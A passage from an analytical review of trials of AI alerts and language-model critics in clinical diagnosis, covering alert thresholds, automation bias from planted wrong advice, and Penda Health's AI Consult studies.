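Raising the threshold for an alert removes false alarms but also some correct warnings. Whether this prevents more errors depends on how often clinicians act on the alerts. Suppose a low-threshold system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a high-threshold version has 60% and 98%. With errors in 5% of visits, the low-threshold system gives 40 correct and 95 false alerts per 1,000 visits, and the high-threshold system gives 30 correct and 19 false. If clinicians act on half of the low-threshold system's correct alerts, it prevents 20 errors. If they trust the high-threshold system more and act on 70%, it prevents 21, with far fewer interruptions. If they act on the same share of correct alerts from both, the low-threshold system prevents more errors. These figures are invented, and designers rarely know the real response rates, which depend on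 how much repeated false alarms reduce clinicians' attention.

Using three colours avoids having to choose a single threshold, since red can be strict and yellow lenient. But clinicians may never open the yellow alerts, which can be important. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until a yellow alert, which she could have ignored, advised checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

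Designers can also make alerts more forceful, up to a hard stop that blocks the order. Poly and colleagues cite findings that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, but warn that hospitals should use them sparingly. The table above shows why. When 30% of alerts are right, a hard stop would block 95 sound plans for every 40 faulty ones, and some of the patients with sound plans would need the treatment urgently.

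Alerts that don't force a response may do little. Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, found that decision support reduced the risk of medication errors by 20% across seven trials, while the single trial of an electronic alert found a 3% reduction, which could be due to chance. The comparison is loose because the decision-support trials included insulin-dose calculators and a system that replaced handwritten charts.

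Penda added social pressure. It tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower for officers who saw the alerts than for those who did not. Managers and respected colleagues then coached officers and showed them how their own rate compared with everyone else's. This addresses the problem of unread warnings, but it makes agreement with the software a measure of performance. By the end, the tenth of officers with the lowest rates left no visits in red. Because some red alerts are wrong, this is not a clear success, and it could easily encourage automation bias.

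Running a critic silently first is a safer way to tune it. Penda did this for the officers without access, logging every response and displaying none, so it could count what they would have seen. Developers can have physicians grade such a log before any alert goes live, then allow interruptions only in the categories where the grades justify them. At Penda, the results did not justify interrupting officers about test orders. The physicians found errors in 29.4% of visits that ended red for tests and 30.7% of those that ended green. The red group was small, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 41%, but on these figures a yellow bell would have been enough.

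## Experiments on written cases

Penda's reviewers often disagreed about which diagnoses were wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether a warning helped. Written patient cases, or vignettes, avoid much of this problem because every participant sees the same patient and experts agree on a scoring scheme in advance. Researchers can also put mistakes into the software's advice without endangering anyone. But someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen the tests, so a vignette cannot show whether a physician would have thought to measure the blood pressure in the left arm.

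### A critic for blood-bank technologists

The clearest result in favour of a critiquing program came from AIDA, which checks how laboratory staff identify antibodies. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave four cases to two groups of medical technologists, one with AIDA's critiques and one with no decision support. The group with the critiques had a lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005, so chance alone would almost never produce a difference this large).

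On three of the cases, the critiques eliminated misdiagnosis. AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover the fourth case, but the technologists with critiques still did better on it, by a margin that chance could explain. That result is weak evidence of a benefit and somewhat better evidence against serious harm, since technologists who followed bad advice would probably have done worse than those who had none. Guerlain and colleagues argue that people who do the analysis themselves have a basis for judging the computer's comments.

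The result may not apply to a physician's diagnosis, because the task was highly structured and AIDA could follow every step. The control group also had no help, so a program that only displayed the correct antibody might have done as well on the three cases its knowledge covered.

Members of the same team also built a program to teach the task. Obradovich, Smith and colleagues (2020) report that none of the 15 students whose instructor used it solved a test case beforehand, and 87% solved the cases afterwards. Among 15 students who used a version with the tutoring functions turned off, the improvement was 20%. The instructor probably accounts for some of that gap. Still, if feedback on one's own work teaches this well, some of a critic's benefit could last after people stop using it, and experiments that test them only while they use it would miss that benefit.

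### Access to GPT-4 without a set procedure

An early trial of language models found almost no benefit. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023. Half could use only their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

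For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored it out of 19 points:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each | 12 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

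A physician who got everything right except the final diagnosis would score 17 out of 19, or 89%. These scores are often called diagnostic accuracy, but a score of 75% does not mean that 75% of the diagnoses were correct.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%, and it outscored the physicians with normal resources by 16 points (interval 2 to 30).

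Physicians scored 76% even though they had access to a model that could score 92%. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had consulted the model, so lack of use alone does not explain the gap. Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians wrote worse prompts than the researchers did, which is plausible because 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a model at most once before. Some physicians may also have seen the right answer and not believed it, which better prompting would not fix.

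GPT-4 is now an old model. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, in which a language model did better than physicians on several reasoning tasks. As models get stronger, the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well physicians perform with its help becomes more of a concern, because physicians can fail to benefit from more of the model's knowledge.

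### The Stanford–Microsoft trial

Everett and colleagues tried to close that gap with a customised version of GPT-4 that analyses the case, compares its view with the physician's and comments on both. They used the same six cases and the same 19-point score. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. The AI gave its opinion first for 27 of them, and for the other 43 after they had written down their own answers.

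| Condition | Cases | Mean score | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal resources | 146 | 75% | The second-opinion group, before seeing the AI's reply |
| AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% | The same physicians, after revising |
| AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% | The first-opinion group |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% | The AI's initial replies in the first-opinion group |

The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so the trial had no separate control group. That group's gain of 6.8 points (interval 4.0 to 9.6) compares the same physicians before and after, so part of it may come from looking at the case again. Earlier experiments found that reflection alone does little for most physicians, which suggests that this part is small, but the trial did not measure it. The first-opinion group's gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) compares different physicians. A weakness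 of this comparison is that the team randomised sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals, and the analysis allowed for differences between physicians but not between sessions.

The second opinion helped most with the 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable. The score on these points rose in 52 cases (36%), fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in 83. These counts add up to 147, one more than the number of cases, but they imply a net gain of about 15 percentage points, which agrees with the reported 14.9. Perfect scores rose from 61 cases to 88. The second opinion therefore improved 52 of the 85 cases that did not already have a perfect score, and 58 cases still had something wrong or missing afterward.

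The 12 cases that got worse are a small drawback. Eleven lost one point and one lost two, so no physician went from a fully correct answer to a completely wrong one. Physicians may not notice when their answers get worse, since about 97% of both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had raised their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

The paper reports the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, and both are probably right. The 90% appears to be a rounded median, since the discussion mentions a median of 89.5% (17 of 19 points), while the results describe 87% as an average. A few poor replies would pull the mean below the median. The physicians' scores of 75%, 82% and 85% are means, so they should be compared with 87%, which puts the AI 2 points ahead of the first-opinion group instead of 5. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, but with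 30 replies the study could easily have missed a real difference. The graders also counted only the first three of the seven next steps the AI suggested, and nobody had told it to rank them, so its score may be slightly too low.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the procedure they designed into the software, not to a better model, since the cases, the scoring and the baseline scores were nearly the same. This is plausible, but no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4. Physicians also knew the technology better by then, and only 6 of the 70 had never used generative AI. The results of the two trials may be consistent, because the earlier interval of −4 to 8 points includes the later gain of 6.8.

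*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly suggests, from the later research, that benefits may be larger when physicians have training in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative procedure. It also notes that most randomised trials used fixed written cases. The software it tested gave spoken suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the physician was still gathering information, and the results included a sign of overreliance.

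### First opinion or second opinion

Seeing the AI's opinion before rather than after giving their own made little difference to physicians' overall scores. Those who saw it first scored 3.0 percentage points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, they scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or roughly a third of a point out of 4. The overall difference was smaller because these 4 points make up only about a fifth of the total, and the groups scored almost the same on listing evidence.

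The 8.9-point lead is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because it comes from a t-test that treats every case as independent even though each physician completed three or four. When planning their own trial, Goh and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of the variation in scores lay between physicians. With 3.6 cases per physician, this would multiply the variance of the estimate by 1.13 to 1.39 and move the lower end of the interval from 1.1 to somewhere between 0.6 and −0.3. The lead was also on one of several secondary outcomes, and testing several makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance.

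If the lead is real, there are several possible reasons:

- An opinion may be more persuasive when it arrives before the physician has formed one. This helps when the AI is usually right, as it was here.
- The second-opinion group's answers leaked into the AI's supposedly independent analysis, so it had less to add.
- Some second-opinion cases lacked the joint analysis, and six physicians in that group did not always follow the procedure.
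- The first-opinion group talked to the AI more. Only 3 of 27 never went beyond the required input, compared with 14 of 43 in the second-opinion group.

Better software would fix the leak and the missing displays, so the trial provides little evidence about which order a well-built system should use. The second-opinion group, which committed first, averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the first-opinion group, a difference that chance could explain. Without the six physicians who departed from the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

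Imaging studies also support having the clinician go first. Everett and colleagues cite several that found anchoring when radiologists saw the AI's conclusions before making their own assessment. One of them, *Who goes first?* by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), tested veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

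If committing to an opinion first makes people discount all advice, it helps when the advice is often wrong and hurts when the advice is nearly always right. The same effect would then explain both the first-opinion group's lead in the Stanford–Microsoft trial and the warnings from radiology. A designer would want a procedure that makes people reject wrong advice more often than right advice, and neither study demonstrates one.

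Outside medicine, Buçinca and colleagues found that delaying explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong recommendations. They also tried making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. By contrast, 98% of physicians in the second-opinion group of the Stanford–Microsoft trial enjoyed using the tool, but they were paid volunteers who were probably already keen on AI.

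### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested how physicians respond when AI advice is wrong. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

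Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% against 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three cases, the average loss on those was about 28 points.

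This is a large effect, and the training did not prevent it. But the trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap is between physicians given flawed advice and those given sound advice, and does not show how either group would have done alone. Some of the gap comes from the benefit of sound advice, which the group given flawed advice did not receive.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals in a simulated study significantly below baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. If accuracy started at 50%, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise it to 91%.

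The most detailed figures on wrong advice come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

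| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made much more difference when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. People with less training may find it hard to tell when advice is hurting them. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

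The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good model's would be, in half of the cases in Pakistan and 30% of the later mammograms. If each wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score by 28 points and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the average loss is only 1.4 points per case. The actual loss may be larger for two reasons. Physicians who see an error once in 20 cases may check less carefully than those who see one in every other case. And a real model's errors cluster in difficult cases, where the physician is least able to catch them, while researchers can plant errors in easy ones.

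*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a partial remedy for this bias in 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

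This is a kind of critic, but it criticises the AI's advice instead of the physician's plan. The result is encouraging, but the two cues always appeared together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The method probably works better on planted errors than on natural ones. A model has a good chance of spotting a planted error because it did not write it, but with natural errors, several models may share the same misconception and all approve a wrong recommendation.

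None of these experiments deliberately gave physicians a wrong objection to a correct plan, which is the mistake a critic is most likely to make. The closest evidence is the 12 cases that got worse in the Stanford–Microsoft trial, but they don't show whether the physician gave in to a bad criticism or adopted a bad suggestion.

### Critiques compared with answers

The most direct comparison in medicine is the antibody experiment Irandoust describes, which compared a critiquing program with one that automated part of the task. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) call it a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. The journal put the paper online in 2020, but the experiment appears to date from the 1990s.

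The size of the effect is unclear because the reported 29% increase in errors with the automated version could be relative or in percentage points. If 40% of the technologists made an error with the critiquing version, a relative increase would mean 52% did with the automated version, while an increase in percentage points would mean 69%. Irandoust attributes the increase to a single case that the program's knowledge did not cover, so the evidence in favour of critiques is based on 32 people and one hard case. The automated version also did only part of the task, which is not quite the same as giving the answer.

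The Goh trial, the Stanford–Microsoft trial and the trials with planted errors all lacked a group that received criticism without an answer. The Stanford–Microsoft system gave its own answer along with its comments, so the trial measured their combined effect. In eight cases the second opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps from 0 to the maximum of 4. A good critique might have led some of these physicians to the right answers, but a much simpler explanation is that the system's list named the correct diagnosis. The smaller improvements, such as the 23 cases that gained a single point, could have come from either.

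The comparison between the two orders is not a substitute, because both groups saw the AI's answer. The first-opinion version did slightly better, and it is closer to an answer-giving system because the physician sees the AI's diagnoses immediately and can skip the critique.

A trial could separate the effect of seeing the AI's answer from the effect of seeing its criticism. All the physicians would first commit to a plan. One group would then see the AI's answer, another would see only its criticism of the plan, a third would see both, and a fourth would reconsider the case without help. Comparison with the fourth group would show how much of the gain comes from taking a second look. Writing the critiques would be the difficult part, because a well-reasoned objection often reveals the diagnosis. The researchers would have to check how often physicians could name the AI's diagnosis from the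 critique alone.

Such a trial would have to be large. Everett and colleagues calculated that they needed 225 cases to detect a difference of 10 points between two groups. The number of cases grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 225 × (10/3)² = 2,500 cases, or nearly 700 physicians at 3.6 cases each. The trial would also need cases in which the AI is wrong, in both its answers and its critiques, because the antibody experiments found the difference in those cases.

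## Trials in working clinics

Clinicians in a working clinic have to gather the facts as well as interpret them, and may be too busy to read the AI's comments. The largest tests of an AI critic in this setting come from Penda Health in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool checks every visit in the background and shows the clinical officer a green, yellow or red signal. Korom and colleagues studied its introduction in early 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues began a randomised trial of its effect on patients four days after that study ended.

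### The 2025 study of errors

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. In the end 57 officers had it and 49 did not. The study reports 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The mismatch probably comes from two swapped digits, since OpenAI gives the size of one group as 20,859 and the paper gives it as 20,589. This doesn't affect the results.

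OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read the officer's notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis covers visits from 1 March onwards.

The paper's relative reductions and numbers needed to treat imply these absolute reductions and approximate error rates:

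| Type of error | Relative reduction | Number needed to treat | Absolute reduction | Rate without → with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 | 8.8 points | 28% → 19% |
| Investigations (tests) | 10.3% | 27.8 | 3.6 points | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 5.5 points | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 7.2 points | 57% → 49% |

Even with the tool, the reviewers found a treatment error in about half of visits. Adjusting for differences between officers, clinics and patients reduced the effect on history-taking to 25% and barely changed the others, but the effect on investigations was no longer statistically significant.

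The tool had much less effect in its first month, which Penda treated as an induction period. Diagnostic errors were 6.4% lower with it (interval −5.6 to 17.1) and treatment errors 4.3% lower (−3.0 to 11.1), so neither result establishes a benefit. Korom and colleagues credit the later improvement largely to coaching. That is plausible, because OpenAI reports that officers had often ignored red alerts without realising how important they were. But Penda's engineers also made the software faster and rewrote prompts that month, so the study cannot isolate the effect of coaching.

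The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, which matters in clinics as busy as Penda's.

Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda's staff telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23). Only about 38% of patients answered, so this is weak evidence either way. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who had received a medicine that physician raters judged inappropriate were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

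Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the group with the tool and five in the other. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose officer did not have access to the tool. It was running silently and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen, for whom the tool recommended oxygen, but the researchers could not establish whether the officer saw the alerts. A red alert before a death is only limited evidence of the tool's value, because nearly half of all visits without it would have started with one.

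Ten of the 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI, which also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Hiding the study's purpose from the reviewers guards against some of the resulting bias, but it does not help if the measure itself favours the tool.

### The 2026 trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues, publishing in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured an outcome closer to what patients care about. Their trial ran in all 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. A statistician randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and the trial followed 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis, and two authors held Penda stock options.

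The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure, also without knowing whether the patient's officer had the tool.

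Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool, and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08) favours the tool but is compatible with no effect or a slight harm.

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the tool, but adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, and the number of patients each group saw in a given clinic depended on who worked there and how busy they were. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585.

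An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool cuts treatment failures by a fifth in each of two clinics, but clinic B has much sicker patients and most of them see officers with the tool:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |
| With the tool | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 112 of 3,500 (3.2%) | 124 of 5,000 (2.5%) |

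The tool looks harmful overall even though it helps in both clinics, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so one busy officer with many failures does not dominate the result. This gives a better estimate than the raw comparison, but it relies on a statistical model to correct an imbalance that remained after randomisation. The model estimated a benefit in 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

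The researchers also lost contact with more patients in the AI Consult group (61) than in the other group (29). That is under 2% of patients, but the difference of 32 is about a third of the number of failures in either group, so the result could shift if many of the missing patients did badly.

The adjusted analysis suggests about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. If the central estimate is right, officers would have to use the tool with about 200 patients to prevent one failure. That would be worthwhile, since the software costs 4 cents a patient to run.

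### Why the trial could not settle the question

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect. Under the same assumptions, including 80% power and a 1.5-fold increase in sample size to account for similarities among patients of the same officer, detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take roughly 40,000 patients.

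Even this may be optimistic. If failures fell by only 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, a trial would need about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, gave the US broadcaster NPR a similar figure of 139,000. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other, so the trial provides almost no evidence on whether the tool prevents them. It also could not have detected a rare harm.

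Reviewers in the 2025 study found a treatment error in more than half of visits, yet treatment failed in about 2% of patients in the trial. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that pass whatever the officer does, and some errors, such as poor control of blood pressure, take years to cause harm. A tool could therefore prevent many real errors without any visible change after 14 days. Many of the errors the reviewers found may also have been minor.

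### Better notes or better care

In both Penda studies, physicians judged care by reading the officers' notes. An officer might examine a child's abdomen, find nothing wrong and not record it. If a red alert then prompts the officer to record the examination, a reviewer who would have marked it as missing no longer counts an error, even though the child received the same care.

This can affect the diagnosis score too. Reviewers in the 2025 study could fault a diagnosis for being more specific than the notes supported, or for omitting a further condition such as anaemia. An officer can correct either fault by writing more. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long for officers with the tool, against 490 for the others.

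Two results from the study fit this worry. The largest reduction was in history and examination, the part of the visit that an officer can most easily improve by typing. The benefit was also larger when language models, rather than physicians, graded the same kind of records. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% by GPT-4.1's grading and 12.7% by the physicians'. One language model had advised the officers on what to write, and another then graded the result. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

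There is also evidence that patient care improved as well as the notes. The reviewers found fewer inappropriate medicines and fewer missing tests in the AI Consult group.

The trial gives a mixed picture. Among 2,000 visits that the expert panel reviewed, officers with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36), treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and completeness of the notes (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). But the improvement did not carry over to the specific conditions that Agweyu and colleagues had chosen to track:

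| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever prescribed antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
| Patients with a fever treated correctly, including by withholding antibiotics | 46% | 42% |
| Antimalarials given after a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 | 6 of 30 |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment | 23.5% | 17.4% |
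| Adults classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% |
| Young children assessed and diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% |

The only significant difference was in the figure for diabetes risk, where officers without the tool did better. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool moved some patients from "at risk" to "already diabetic", which is possible but untested. Several comparisons are too small to rule out a useful benefit. For example, only 315 patients had a fever high enough to enter the antibiotic comparison, and the odds ratio for correct treatment has an interval of 0.48 to 1.55.

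Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of 15 US cents per patient (interval 4 to 25 cents), which is more than the 4 cents the model cost. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics instead of prescribing fewer. The 4 cents also excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Still, spending is a useful measure because better notes alone cannot lower it.

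### A test with physicians who saw the patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested AI feedback on care plans in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker, who has less training than a physician, examined each patient and drafted a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient. Later, the physician rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which one came after the comments.

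The model critiqued the health workers' reasoning. They changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them provide better care.

Physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The comments reduced this share by 0.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of plans that missed a diagnosis did not change. The share missing medicines fell by 2.5 points and the share missing care instructions by 2.2, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The comments may have prevented some of the most harmful plans, but the evidence for this was not statistically firm.

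For 59 patients, Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians rate the plans from the written notes. The two kinds of reviewer gave quite different answers about the same patients:

| Change after the model's comments | Academic physicians, from notes | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
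| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

Only the three reductions in the academic physicians' ratings were significant. This supports the worry about notes, but the team deliberately chose cases in which the treating physician had seen a large potential harm or a large change, so the 59 patients are not typical. The gap of about 12 points in the first row is also just short of significance by a rough calculation.

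The academic physicians may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and perhaps a better sense of the long-term risks. But the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep up with more aggressive treatment.

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whatever the workers or physicians had ordered. After the model's comments, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, which is an improvement. They also ordered more tests for the other two conditions without finding more disease. The share of patients for whom workers planned an anaemia test rose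 from 9.1% to 14.5%, but the share who had anaemia and whom they did not plan to test only fell from 10.0% to 9.8%.

Part of the explanation is that an AI critic relying on a worker's notes cannot correct for a symptom the worker never asked about. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its comments improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

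These results may not apply to Penda. The Nigerian workers had no coaching, saw only 25 to 40 patients each, and would ordinarily have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. They also knew that no one would carry out their plans, so they had less reason to weigh the comments. Even so, the study is the best available evidence on whether ratings based on notes can be trusted, and it suggests that such ratings can overstate a critic's benefit.

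### What officers did with the advice

A critic helps only if clinicians act on its good comments and reject its bad ones. The expert panel found that most of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed in the trial gave sound advice, and only 4% were to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. According to Agweyu and colleagues, officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Clinicians follow most drug alerts less often.

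The panel nevertheless considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers had ignored the advice completely in only 232, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. In most of these, the officer had probably done part of what a sound alert recommended but not the rest. However, the panel could again judge only from the record, and an officer may have skipped a test because the patient could not pay for it, without recording the reason.

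Penda's coaching may have made a difference. During the 2025 study, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20% among officers with the tool, but stayed near 40% among the rest. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement because they wanted to measure the tool under routine conditions. The ratings still improved, but the tool might have a larger effect with more active management, which would also put more pressure on officers to agree with it.

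*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to open with a button. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked for a full consultation. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of these visits but contained invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4%, often because the model misread an abbreviation. In one case it took "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

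Officers changed nothing in 62% of visits. The physicians had found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, and the model's advice led officers to remove the risk fully or partly in 118 of them (22%). The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. At first sight, officers seem to have been far more likely to take bad advice than good.

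When the researchers later re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who keeps the original plan in such a case appears to have adopted harmful advice without changing anything. Part of the 58% therefore probably reflects the model agreeing with the officer's mistake, the same weakness that content steering produces in experiments. This is still a failure, because a critic that approves a mistake removes a reason to look again, but it differs from an officer abandoning a sound plan. The researchers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

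Health workers in the Nigerian study also had trouble filtering the model's advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's. The usual safeguard against an imperfect critic is to leave the final decision to the clinician, and that safeguard was weak in both settings. These clinicians had three-year diplomas, so physicians might do better.

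### Learning and loss of skill

A critic could have effects that outlast the individual visit. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. The first check comes before the officer has received any advice on that part of the visit, so the fall suggests that officers had learned to avoid the mistakes that caused alerts. Changes to the prompts cannot explain the fall, because the software silently checked the comparison group's notes with the same prompts.

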